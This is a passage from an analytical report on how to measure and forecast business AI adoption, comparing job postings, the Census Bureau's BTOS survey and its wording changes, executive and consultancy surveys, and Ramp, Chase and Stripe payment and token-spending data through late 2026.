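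The estimated increase of 0.4 points is also more than four times the average share of a firm's postings that mentioned generative AI, which was only 0.09%. Yet the same 10-point rise in remote hiring raised the chance that a firm mentioned generative AI at all by only about 0.9 points, from a base of 3.6%. For both results to hold for a typical firm, the average share of such postings among firms that have any would have to rise from about 2.5% to 11%. The effect may instead come from a small group of firms that respond unusually strongly. Leaving out the technology sector cuts the estimate across firms to 2.12, or about 0.2 points for each 10 points of remote hiring, but hardly changes the estimate within firms.

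The instrument could fail in a way these checks would miss, because cities with many jobs that people can do from home also have many office workers for whom generative AI is useful. After 2022, an insurer in such a city may have learned about the technology from its neighbors, or found it easier to recruit people who knew it, even if its staff had never worked remotely. Trends from before 2019 cannot rule this out because generative AI was not yet in general use.

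Schubert acknowledges a further limitation of measuring adoption through job postings, which show formal hiring plans but miss informal use by existing staff. Remote work also led firms to advertise more computing and data science jobs, which are more likely to mention generative AI. A firm with many such vacancies would therefore score higher than one whose accountants and sales staff had informally started using a chatbot.

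The smaller estimate, from the ordinary regression, is the relevant one for a forecaster, who usually doesn't know whether a firm hired many remote workers because of competition for staff. That estimate is about 0.035 points more generative AI postings for each 10 points of remote hiring. Past remote hiring could still help identify which firms will adopt early, but it is a fixed number for each firm, so it cannot show when adoption will speed up or slow down.

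## Firm surveys and firms' forecasts of their own AI use

Surveys give more direct evidence of firms' AI use and plans than job advertisements do. In its biweekly survey, the BTOS, the Census Bureau asks US firms whether they used AI in the last two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. Answers to the first question are the main official measure of AI adoption in the United States, while the second yields a forecast that can be checked six months later.

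### How the BTOS works

Each year the Census Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, from nearly all employers outside farming and government. It divides the sample into six panels and contacts one panel, about 200,000 businesses, every two weeks, so each business is contacted once every 12 weeks (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). The Bureau publishes results quickly. For example, it released the answers it collected from October 5 to 18, 2026, on October 22.

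The survey is voluntary, and most firms don't reply. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives a response rate of around 10% for the winter of 2025–26, down from about 16% two years earlier. Each survey still gets about 20,000 responses, which the Bureau weights so that respondents resemble the whole sample by state, industry and size. However, it uses only three size classes, the largest of which starts at 20 workers, and it can't correct for a difference in interest in AI between firms that respond and firms that don't. If 20% of firms use AI, and 12% of users but only 10% of non-users respond, the survey would report a rate of 23%. A constant bias would distort the estimated level of adoption more than the trend, but the bias may have changed as the response rate fell.

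In late 2025, about 10 to 11% of respondents didn't know whether their firm used AI, according to Allen. The Bureau keeps them in the total when it calculates the adoption rate. Leaving them out would have raised the rate at the time from 18% to about 20%.

The rotation of panels causes some odd dips. In Kent Applied's tabulation, the share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI fell from 21.6% to 18.6% between two successive surveys early in 2026, then recovered to 21.8% two weeks later. Twelve weeks after that dip, the share fell again, from 21.9% to 20.2%, then rose to 23.7%. The same panel of firms gave both low readings, as well as the low first reading of 18.1% in November 2025. That panel probably happens to contain fewer health care businesses that use AI. Analysts can avoid the problem by averaging six surveys or by comparing each panel with its own answers 12 weeks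 earlier.

### The series and its two breaks

The Bureau began asking about AI in September 2023 and has since changed the question twice.

| Period | Firms using AI | Firms expecting to use it within six months | Question wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | | Producing goods or services |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | Producing goods or services |
| Late 2024 | 6.1% | | Producing goods or services |
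| Early 2025 | about 7% | about 9% | Producing goods or services |
| Autumn 2025 | 10% | 14% | Producing goods or services |
| November 3–16, 2025 | 17.3% | about 21% | Any business function |
| April 2026 | 19.8% | 23.0% | Any business function |
| September 21 – October 4, 2026 | 24.6% | | Any business function |
| October 5–18, 2026 | 24.2% | | "Super Intelligence" |
| October 19 – November 1, 2026 | 25.0% | | "Super Intelligence" |

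*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures up to February 2024. The rate for late 2024 comes from *Goldman Sachs*, a PYMNTS news report on the bank's research. Yu and colleagues quote the pairs of figures for autumn 2025 and April 2026.

Adoption differed greatly between industries from the start. In autumn 2023, the Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) reported adoption rates of 13.8% in the information sector, which includes software and data processing, and 9.1% in professional, scientific and technical services. By early August 2025, one in four information businesses used AI, roughly ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025).

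Until the autumn of 2025, the question covered only the use of AI "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no. In November 2025 the Bureau began to ask about "any of its business functions", and the national rate rose from 10% to 17.3%. The new wording accounts for nearly all of the jump. A federal shutdown had stopped the survey for six weeks before the change, but at the previous year's pace, adoption would have grown by only about half a percentage point in that time.

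Multiplying the old figures by 1.73 to join the two parts would be a mistake, because the jump at the break differed by industry. Allen's figures show that the rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. A law firm's core work is the service it sells, so the old question probably already covered much of its AI use, while a factory may use AI mainly in its office. The right multiplier therefore depends on which firms use AI and for what, and both change over time.

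The second break came with the survey that the Bureau began collecting on October 19, 2026. To comply with Executive Order 14434, issued that September, the Bureau reworded the question to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" and to explain that this was formerly called AI. Willison compared the questionnaires and wondered whether the new wording would affect the results.

The new name has had little visible effect so far. The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%, slightly below the roughly 25.1% and 25.6% expected if the national rate had kept rising by about 0.5 points per survey, as it did from July to October. But the same two panels had given 21.8% and 22.4% twelve weeks earlier, so their rates rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points, about as much as the six-survey average had risen over the previous twelve weeks. The Bureau also replaced the question's examples, swapping technical terms such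 as "machine learning" and "natural language processing" for everyday uses such as marketing, coding and customer service. The unfamiliar name may have lowered the rate while the clearer examples raised it, and two surveys are too few to separate those effects.

### What the European question finds

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a yearly survey that asks firms whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. Alexander Bick and four co-authors, writing for the St. Louis Fed, used the survey to explain why American firms reported less AI use than European firms even though American workers reported more than European workers.

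Among EU firms that used AI, about 21% used it in production, 35% in marketing and sales, and 31% in organizing business processes. On average across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose was five times the share using it in production. Bick and his co-authors applied that ratio to the 7% of US firms that used AI in production in early 2025, and estimated that about 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose.

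The Bureau's new question later tested this estimate. Just before the change, the old question put AI use at 10%. The European relationship predicts 45.4% from that figure. The new question put AI use at 17%. The old wording did miss a good deal of AI use, as Bick and his co-authors had argued, but far less than they predicted.

They attribute the remaining gap mainly to the European survey's list of technologies. A manager who would answer no to a general question about AI may answer yes when a list names speech recognition or text generation. The European survey also leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but applying the same cutoff to the BTOS makes little difference. Another possible reason is that American firms interpreted "producing goods or services" broadly, so the old figure already included some office uses.

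### Why one survey gave 18% and another 78%

The 78% employment-weighted rate for November 2025 comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which surveys senior leaders at US firms. Weighting the BTOS answers by employment raises its rate only from 18% to 32%, so a 46-point gap between the two surveys remains unexplained.

One likely reason is that different people answer the surveys. The BTOS goes to a business's registered contact, who may not know what colleagues in other departments are doing. Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives have the best view of how AI will affect their firms. But executives may also feel pressure to report AI use because investors and boards expect it.

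A survey of individuals suggests that the BTOS misses a substantial amount of AI use. In November 2025, about 41% of the workforce said they used generative AI for work. Most of them presumably have colleagues who don't, so the share of workers employed at firms where anyone uses AI should be well above 41%. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that this share was also 41% in the BTOS supplement. Both figures could be right only if everyone at those firms used AI and nobody at other firms did. The comparison is imperfect because the BTOS excludes government employers. Also, only about 35% of the workforce had used generative AI in the previous week, but even that figure would require 86% of the workers at AI-using firms to be users themselves.

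The wording of the question also affects the measured rate, which in the Atlanta survey was 78% for AI of any kind but about 54% for large language models. Allen suggests that BTOS respondents may still have substantial uses in mind, because the survey originally asked only about production.

The executives' own use was often light. Thirty-five percent said they used AI for up to an hour a week, and 29% for one to five hours. The 78% rate therefore includes many workers whose employers may have barely started using AI.

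Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI, and 75% expected to use it within three years. The St. Louis Fed attributes much of the difference between these results and those of the BTOS to how responses are weighted. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity.

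A measure of AI adoption gives little early warning if it starts at 69% and is expected to reach only 75% in three years. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) asks a stricter question, so more firms have yet to answer yes, and firms expected a rise of about 4 percentage points in six months. When most firms already meet a low threshold for AI use, it is more useful to ask how intensively they use it.

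Consultancy surveys produce even higher rates. In McKinsey's 2026 survey of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, nearly nine in ten reported regular AI use somewhere in their organization. According to Benaich, 36% of respondents worked at organizations with revenue above $1 billion. In the United States, fewer than 1% of firms have even 250 workers. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world output, which corrects the balance between countries but not between large and small firms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites the result in a discussion of how deeply AI is becoming embedded in business processes. The result is better evidence that some use is nearly universal at large organizations than that AI is deeply embedded in them, because respondents could answer yes if one team used AI in one function.

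### What expected use can predict

The share of firms that expect to use AI can be lower or higher than the later adoption rate, even when every firm judges its own chances correctly, because each firm can only answer yes, no or "do not know". Suppose that 20 out of 100 firms use AI and will continue, while another 20 each have a 30% chance of starting within six months. If those other 20 firms all answer no, expected use is 20%, but adoption will probably rise to about 26%. If their chance is instead 60% and they all answer yes, expected use is 40%, but adoption will probably reach only about 32%.

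Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared expected AI use in the BTOS with actual use six months later, for surveys from 2023 to 2026. On average, businesses predicted their use to within 2 percentage points, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. Adoption at first grew more slowly than businesses expected, then briefly grew faster, and has recently been close to expectations.

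An average error within 2 points was easy to achieve in 2024, when the national rate changed by less than 2 points in six months. A forecast of no change would also have been within 2 points. By 2026 the rate was rising by 3 to 5 points in six months, so the same error would be a better result.

The trade publication TechInformed reports some of the figures behind these findings. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter over six months, but it grew by 14%. The 14% figure is hard to reconcile with the national series, which rose by 46%, from 3.7% to 5.4%, between September 2023 and February 2024. The two calculations may average the surveys or weight the industries differently. Firms' February 2024 forecast is clearer evidence that they were too optimistic at first. They expected 6.6% by early autumn, but the rate was still 5.9 to 6.1%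 late in the year.

### Firms against simple forecasts

Published figures allow a rough comparison between firms' forecasts and forecasts that assume either no change or a continued trend. Each entry below is the forecast minus the outcome, in percentage points.

| Forecast made | Outcome about six months later | Firms' own forecast | No change | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | about 6.0% | +0.6 | −0.6 | +1.3 |
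| Start of 2025 | about 9% | about 0 | −2.9 | −2.5 |
| November 2025 – January 2026 | 21.1% | +0.9 | −3.3 | not available |
| April 2026 | 24.6% | −1.6 | −4.8 | −1.7 |

On the three dates for which all the forecasts are available, firms' forecasts missed by an average of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the trend forecast and 2.8 for the no-change forecast. The early comparisons rely on rounded figures. For example, the two simple forecasts for the start of 2025 begin from the late 2024 figure of 6.1%. If they began from the first-quarter average of 7%, they would miss by less, about 2 points for no change and 1 point for the trend, but firms' forecasts would still be more accurate.

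Most of the advantage of firms' forecasts over the trend comes from the start of 2025, just before adoption accelerated. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organization, found that expected use began to rise faster in August 2024, about six months before current use did.

The Census Bureau replaced its sample in August 2024, but this probably did not cause the rise in expected use. If the new sample had contained more firms keen on AI, current use should have risen at the same time, and it did not. The acceleration is therefore fairly good evidence that expected use can lead adoption, though it is only one episode.

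Firms' forecasts are also useful when a series is too new to show a trend, as in the winter of 2025–26, when the Bureau had just changed the question. Firms answered the questions about both current and expected use in the new wording, so analysts had a usable forecast from the first survey. The six surveys from November to January gave an expected rate of 22%, and the actual rate averaged 21.1% in the six surveys exactly 26 weeks later. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) puts expected use at about 21% at the end of 2025, which would make the error even smaller.

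A forecast made before a change in a survey's wording can't be compared directly with results collected after it. In the autumn of 2025, firms expected an adoption rate of 14% under the old wording. Six months later, the new question gave a rate of about 19%. An analyst who compared those figures would conclude that adoption had far exceeded expectations, when most of the difference came from the change in wording.

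By April 2026, the firms' forecast was no more accurate than the trend. Both pointed to about 23%, but the actual rate was 24.6%. Highfill and Samuels think the improvement up to late 2025 may show that businesses are learning to judge where they can use AI, but say they need a longer series to confirm it. The April miss suggests that any such learning has not made firms' forecasts reliable when adoption accelerates again.

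### Errors by industry

Firms' forecasts of their own AI use were accurate nationally, but errors were larger in individual industries. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reports that accuracy varied greatly between industries. According to TechInformed, firms in professional services and in finance and insurance underestimated how much their AI use would grow between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

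These two industries already had high rates of AI use. Goldschlag found that in November 2025 both expected an increase of about 3 percentage points over six months, while education, wholesale trade and manufacturing expected 5 to 6. An analyst who ranked industries by expected growth would have underrated two of the most important ones. Firms that already use AI heavily may be quicker to find further uses, or the remaining firms in those industries may feel more pressure from competitors.

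Some of the variation is probably sampling noise. Goldschlag gives standard errors of 1 to 3 percentage points for industry rates in a single survey. If the expected rate and the later actual rate each have a standard error of 2 points, the difference between them has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. An exactly right forecast would then appear wrong by more than 5.5 points in about one comparison in 20. Averaging six surveys for each rate would reduce that margin to a little over 2 points.

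About 30% of finance firms used AI in late 2025, and 33.9% did in the spring, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. The increase was slightly larger than the 3 points firms had expected, but the Bureau did not find a statistically significant change since December. About 39% of finance firms then expected to be using AI within another six months, but a forecast of 5-point growth in one industry deserves less confidence than a forecast of the same size for the whole country.

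### The false alarm of September 2025

In September 2025, Apollo Global Management charted a dip in AI use among firms with at least 250 workers. The six-survey average had fallen from about 14% in July to about 12%, but the decline did not last. An analyst at the time could have made several checks before concluding that AI use was falling.

The first check is the number of large firms in the sample. They supplied about 2.2% of BTOS responses in late 2025, or roughly 440 per survey. If 13% of large firms use AI, the standard error for one survey is at least

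√(0.13 × 0.87 / 440) = 0.016, or 1.6 points

Averaging six surveys reduces the standard error to about 0.65 points. Two such averages taken eight weeks apart share two surveys, and the standard error of their difference is about 0.75 points. A fall of 2 points is more than twice that, so simple sampling noise doesn't easily explain it.

There are still good reasons to doubt the decline. Weighting adds noise, so the true standard error is larger than the one calculated here. Measuring from the highest point also selects a reading that chance may have pushed upward. And with seven size classes on the chart, it was more likely that at least one would dip by chance.

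Another possible explanation for the decline is a change in which large firms were surveyed. The Census Bureau replaced its entire sample on July 14, 2025, just as the large-firm rate peaked, and over the following weeks the six-survey average included more answers from the new firms and fewer from the old ones. The decline may therefore partly reflect differences between the two groups rather than firms giving up AI. The Bureau also contacts some firms by letter the first time and by email alone afterwards, which could change who responds. Firm-level records could settle the matter by showing whether the same large firms changed their answers from yes to no.

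Other BTOS figures showed no sign of a general decline in AI use. The national rate was 9.7% in early August and about 10% in September, as the smallest firms continued to adopt AI. Adoption may really have slowed somewhat, since Allen found that growth had slowed in most of the large industries in the second quarter. But 14% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, 4 points more than already were. That gap had been only 2 to 3 points at the start of the year.

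The direction of the forecast alone is weak evidence. Expected use exceeded current use at every date for which both figures are available, so the forecast would have pointed to growth whatever was about to happen. The widening gap between expected and current use is better evidence, because it suggested that adoption would speed up. But the gap was a national figure, and the national rate depends almost entirely on small firms. An analyst would have needed the expected rate for large firms to dismiss the alarm with confidence.

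Confirmation took months because the shutdown and the change of question ended the old series, and the new question did not produce a full six-survey average until February 2026. That spring, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. The Census Bureau found that use had increased since December among firms with 20 or more workers but had not changed significantly among smaller firms.

### Motives, use and output

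Firms have predicted whether they would use AI more reliably than they have predicted its results. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons early adopters gave for using AI in 2016 to 2018 with what later happened in their industries. Productivity grew faster in industries where firms had more often wanted to expand their range of goods or services, TechInformed reports. But labor's contribution to output growth did not fall significantly where firms had wanted to automate labor. Industry averages may hide effects within individual firms, since fewer than 6% of firms used AI at the time.

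*AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, compares economic output with two measures of AI use from the second quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026: the share of workers in each industry in each state who told the polling company Gallup that they used AI frequently, and the BTOS rate for each industry. Real output had grown more since 2020 in industries and states where more workers reported frequent use, but the paper found no such pattern with the BTOS rate.

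This does not show that the worker survey is a leading indicator of output, because the output figures end in 2024, before Gallup asked the workers about their AI use. Makridis and colleagues describe their estimates as retrospective and not causal. Industries that were already growing may have had more money and more reason to adopt AI.

The comparison also doesn't show that workers give better answers than firms. The BTOS measure assigns an industry the same rate in every state, so it cannot help explain why software companies grew faster in one state than another. It also pools surveys from before and after the November 2025 wording change, which raised the reported rate much more in some industries than others. A fairer comparison would use BTOS rates for each industry in each state, all from surveys with the same wording.

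## Payments to AI vendors

A purchase leaves a record even if the firm's survey respondent doesn't know about it, so companies that process business payments can count the firms that buy AI without surveying them. The Ramp AI Index is the series that analysts most often compare with the official BTOS rate.

### How the Ramp AI Index is made

Ramp sells corporate cards and software for paying bills and controlling expenses. Its customers upload receipts and invoices, and Ramp's models extract the text and identify AI purchases from the seller's name and the items on the bill. AI purchases include chatbot subscriptions, coding agents (AI programs that write software) and tokens. Ramp says it counts a business as an adopter in any month when the business pays any amount for an AI product or service. Read literally, this means a company that pays for a year in advance counts only in the month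 it pays.

The first edition of Ramp's index, published in spring 2025, covered more than 30,000 businesses (Ramp, 2025), and the index now covers more than 85,000. Software startups make up less than 10% of Ramp's customers, but Ramp acknowledges that its customers are larger, faster-growing and more "tech-forward" than the average US business. Because the sample has nearly tripled, some of the change in the index may come from new customers rather than from existing customers buying AI.

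Ramp also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a product for tracking AI bills. Its *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) describes AI as the "most under-managed spend category". This interest is a reason to check Ramp's conclusions, but its economists also publish results that make AI look less impressive. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reported that in less than a year, Sunday's share of weekly token use had fallen from 9.8% to 6.3%, close to Sunday's share of card payments. This suggests that employees start most AI work during office hours.

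Ramp often writes "U.S. businesses" when it means its own customers, and others repeat the phrase. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026, citing only the Ramp index.

*How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains Ramp's June 2026 revision of the index, which added spending per employee and separated subscriptions, coding agents and tokens. Ramp also changed how it tracks purchases from OpenAI and Anthropic, so figures for individual vendors from before and after the revision can't be reliably compared. Ramp said it changed focus because the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%", although its own index was still below 60%.

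### Why the index is so much higher than the official rate

In March 2026, the Ramp index was 50.4% and the BTOS rate was 18.9%. Ramp's customers are larger than average, but firm size explains little of the gap, and no reweighting by size could close it. In September, 50.0% of Ramp's customers with 1 to 24 employees paid for AI. In Willison's averages of BTOS data up to early October, the rate was 23.3% for firms with one to four workers and only 40.7% for firms with 250 or more.

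The mix of industries doesn't explain the gap either. In March, 68% of Ramp's customers in finance paid for AI, twice the rate the Census Bureau's BTOS found for finance firms that spring. Either Ramp's customers differ from other firms of the same size and industry, or the BTOS misses a great deal of AI use.

JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) looked for payments to more than 500 AI tools by 4.6 million small firms with Chase business accounts. By December 2025, 26.1% of the firms with employees had paid for AI at least once since 2019. The share that paid in that month can't have been higher and was probably much lower. In the same month, the Ramp index was 46.6% and the BTOS rate was about 18%. The payment rate among these more ordinary firms is therefore much closer to the official rate, which suggests that most of the gap between the Ramp index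 and the BTOS reflects which firms choose Ramp. The evidence is not conclusive, because Chase may not see subscriptions charged to another bank's card.

The Ramp index misses free tools, employees' personal accounts and AI bundled into other software, such as Google's Gemini models in Google Workspace, because Ramp records no payment for AI in these cases. BTOS respondents can count these uses, so the omission narrows the gap between the two measures and can't explain why the Ramp index is higher.

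Payment data can also overstate AI use, because a firm may pay for tools it doesn't use. A firm with a forgotten subscription stays in the Ramp index every month, even though it could truthfully tell the Census Bureau that it had not used AI in the last two weeks. Payment records alone can't show how common this is.

Ramp was right that the old question in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) missed AI use in office work. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes Bureau interviews in which some respondents first answered no and then described using AI for hiring or accounting. But even with the broader question, Ramp's adoption rate and the Bureau's differed by nearly 30 percentage points.

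### The pause of November 2025

The Ramp index has appeared to stall several times. *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) described the end of a ten-month rise. Ramp then reported a fall of half a point for June 2025. A month later it updated its model to capture more token purchases and new kinds of subscription, and the revised fall was smaller. By then the index was rising again.

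In autumn 2025, analysts drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same figures. On November 19, Kharazian reported in *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) that the Ramp index had risen 0.9 points in October, to 44.8%. Nine days later, Apollo published *AI adoption rates starting to flatten out across all firm sizes* (2025), a pair of charts, one of BTOS data and one of the Ramp index.

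The next reading seemed to support Apollo. The index stayed at about 45% in November, with slight declines in finance and technology. In *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025), Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, asked whether the AI bubble was popping but declined to say that it was. Growth resumed in December, when the index rose by 1.6 points, its largest monthly gain since April, and by March the index had passed 50%.

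Part of it may have been seasonal, since Ramp has seen AI spending fall around November and December. Firms' own forecasts in the BTOS proved fairly accurate that winter and were a better guide to the months ahead than the latest Ramp reading.

### Do payments lead the official rate?

The table compares Ramp's published figures with the BTOS rate. From November 2025 on, each month's BTOS figure is the average of the surveys in Kent Applied's table whose reference periods ended that month.

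| Month | Ramp AI Index | BTOS | BTOS wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 41.3% | 9.3% | Goods or services |
| July 2025 | 43.3% | 8.4% | Goods or services |
| October 2025 | 44.8% | No survey | |
| November 2025 | 45% | 17.3% | Any business function |
| December 2025 | 46.6% | 17.8% | Any business function |
| March 2026 | 50.4% | 19.0% | Any business function |
| August 2026 | 55.2% | 22.8% | Any business function |
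| September 2026 | 55.9% | 23.8% | Any business function |
| October 2026 | 56.8% | Question reworded | |

Under the old wording, both series slowed at about the same time, so neither slowdown could have been predicted from the other series. Allen dates the slowdown in the BTOS to the second quarter of 2025, and the Ramp index weakened in May and June. Kharazian (2025) pointed out in *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* that the Ramp index rose that month while the BTOS fell. But the Census Bureau replaced the BTOS sample in July, so the fall may not have been real.

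The November pause would have been a useful test, but the government shutdown and the new question left no comparable BTOS figure for October, so there is no way to tell whether the official rate also paused.

After that, the Ramp index's growth slowed from about 1.4 points a month between November and March to 0.9 between March and September, while the BTOS rate's growth rose from about 0.4 to 0.8 points a month. Ramp's rapid winter growth may have been an early sign of faster growth among firms in general, but two unrelated S-curves would produce the same pattern. If nearly all firms eventually adopt AI, growth is fastest at around 50% adoption. Ramp's customers reached that level in March, while the BTOS rate is still below it. Ramp's June revision also falls in the middle of the period compared.

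Past growth in AI adoption among Ramp's customers is a poor forecast of the national rate, although Ramp's economists suggest that these customers show where other businesses will end up. The Ramp index was about 26% at the start of 2025 and rose roughly 3 points a month until June. The BTOS rate reached nearly 25% in the autumn of 2026 but was rising only about 0.9 points a month. If other businesses were following the same path with a delay, the BTOS rate should have been rising as fast as the Ramp index did at that stage. Ramp's customers may still show which products or uses will spread next.

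The record is too short to establish that payments lead adoption. Data collected under the wording introduced in November 2025 include only ten monthly changes through September, far too few for a Granger test.

The older record is longer, but Ramp has since changed its methods and revised its figures. Its summer report, for example, put the index at 56% for July 2026. Ramp later reported 55.2% for August and said adoption was still growing that month, so it had presumably lowered the July figure.

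The Ramp index has grown more slowly since the spring. If it leads the BTOS rate by about six months, growth in the BTOS rate should slow by early 2027. The first surveys with the October 2026 wording do not yet show a slowdown.

### Spending per employee

As more firms pay for AI, the share that pay becomes a less useful measure of how firms differ. In the summer of 2026, the median business paying for AI spent $12 per employee a month, while the median among the top 1% was $7,401, according to TechInformed (2026). PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) dates the figures to July and gives about $650 for the top 10%. If the median firm raised its spending from $12 to $650, the share of firms that pay for AI would not change.

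Low average spending per employee may hide a department that uses AI every day. Small businesses that paid AI vendors spent $23 per employee, compared with $3 at businesses with 100 or more employees. But a company with 1,000 employees could average $3 by buying $30 subscriptions for 100 of them.

Median spending can also fall while existing customers spend more. In the Chase data, median monthly spending per firm fell from about $80 in 2022 to $30 in 2025. But firms that had started paying in 2019 raised their monthly spending from about $50 that year to $90 in 2025. The overall median fell because many newcomers bought entry-level subscriptions at $20 to $30. JPMorganChase could distinguish this from existing customers cutting back only by following the same firms over time.

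JPMorganChase also compared firms that paid consistently with firms that paid sporadically. There were about 1.2 consistent payers for each sporadic one in 2022 and 2023, and nearly 1.8 in 2025. Repeated payment is better evidence of integration than a first purchase, though some consistent payers may have subscriptions that renew automatically.

Total spending mostly reflects a small group of companies. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, estimates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of these businesses are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. A surge in total spending may therefore reveal little about the typical firm.

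The first figures for these heavy spenders are also unreliable. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that spending per employee in the top 1% fell 9.7%, from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August. Ramp's later table gives $8,568 for August, which is higher than the original July figure. Ramp had warned that late transactions could change the first estimate, which was too incomplete to show that a decline had started.

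### Tokens, coding agents and falling prices

Token bills reflect how intensively organizations use AI more closely than subscriptions do, because they rise and fall with use. Ramp's token data come only from customers that use its tool for tracking these bills, so they cover an even narrower group than the main index does.

Spending on coding agents shows that AI has reached software development, and engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. If that growth continues, it would be an early sign that organizations are integrating AI into a second kind of work, which the number of paying firms would not have revealed. However, the series is new, and four months of data are not enough to rule out that a few large contracts or a change in how Ramp classifies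 spending caused the increase.

Spending equals usage times price, so falling prices make any measure in dollars harder to interpret. In the week ending October 23, 2026, businesses in the token sample used 37.1% more tokens than four weeks earlier but spent only 8.9% more. The average price per token had therefore fallen by about 21% (1.089 / 1.371 = 0.794).

If prices drop enough, a company can spend less on AI even as it uses more. Ramp reported that the average price per million tokens fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68 around the end of the summer. At that price, a company would have to use about 70% more tokens to spend as much as before. If its use grew by 50%, its bill would fall by about 11%, and an analyst who looked only at spending would wrongly conclude that the company was using less AI.

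The average price also falls when companies switch to cheaper models. Some businesses have told Ramp that they now make a cheaper model the default for all employees. Measuring tokens instead of spending avoids this problem, but a token from a small model that sorts emails may represent much less work than a token from a leading model that writes software. An analyst needs the number of tokens, the price and the type of model to understand a change in spending.

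*Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) measures payments from the seller's side, using the revenue that nearly 20,000 AI businesses receive through the payment company Stripe. It compares the same businesses over time so that businesses new to Stripe don't distort the growth rate. Revenue grew at an annual rate of about 80% in the 13 weeks to November 8, down from 140% a few months earlier. Spending growth may therefore have cooled outside Ramp's customer base too. However, revenue doesn't measure how many organizations are buying, and its growth can slow because prices have fallen.

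### What firms plan to spend

Payment records cover only past purchases. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked executives what their firms had spent on AI in 2025 and what they expected to spend in 2026, including software, subscriptions, hardware, training and IT support. In *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report spending of $1,358 per employee in 2025 and expected spending of $2,068 in 2026, an increase of about 50%. These figures give more weight to larger employers.

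A few firms strongly influence these averages, so Barrero and colleagues capped answers at the 99th percentile. Without the cap, average planned spending for 2026 would be $3,108 per employee. More than half of respondents expected to spend $200 or less per employee that year, while the top 10% planned to spend at least $2,800. The typical figure roughly matches Ramp's median of $12 a month, or $144 a year, even though the Atlanta question covers more kinds of spending and includes firms that spend nothing.

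Spending plans also differ between industries. Professional and business services firms expected to raise spending by 74%, to $3,470 per employee, while manufacturers expected to raise it from $672 to nearly $900. These answers could be an early sign of where firms will use AI more intensively, which can't be learned by asking only whether a firm will use AI.

Nobody has yet tested how accurate the plans are. Researchers can compare them with actual spending only after 2026 ends, and one year would be too little to show whether such plans are reliable. Falling prices also complicate the test. The executives answered in March, when Ramp's token price peaked for the year, so a firm might use more AI than it planned in 2026 and still spend less than it budgeted. A follow-up survey should therefore ask how much AI firms use as well as how much they spend on it.

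### Data-center investment

Analysts sometimes treat technology companies' spending on data centers as a sign of how fast other businesses are adopting AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made $412 billion of capital investments in 2025, about 1.3% of US economic output, according to the Federal Reserve. They spent $131 billion of it in the fourth quarter, when the Ramp index paused.

This spending measures the capacity suppliers expect to need. It may come before customers use that capacity, but it depends on forecasts that can be wrong. The companies also use data centers to train models, serve consumers and run their own products, none of which requires another organization to adopt AI. Some of their capital spending has nothing to do with AI.

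A small number of business customers may be enough to fill the new data centers. If 1% of businesses provide 80% of the leading AI vendors' revenue, those businesses can increase demand for capacity by using more tokens, even if the number of firms using AI stays the same. To learn whether the new capacity serves more organizations, an analyst would need the vendors' customer counts and each customer's usage.

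## Usage records from organizations that bought AI tools

An AI vendor's records show whether anyone at a company has used the tool it bought, whereas a bill shows only the purchase. For each customer, the vendor can count weekly users, the messages they send and the tokens the model produces in reply. These records are the closest available measure of integration, the regular use of AI in an organization's work.

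A vendor's usage records cover only its own product, so they miss employees' use of rival tools or personal accounts. They show that someone asked for a draft, but not whether the company changed how it produces such documents. Vendors also decide who may study the records, and much of the published research comes from OpenAI and Microsoft staff.

### The distance between a license and use

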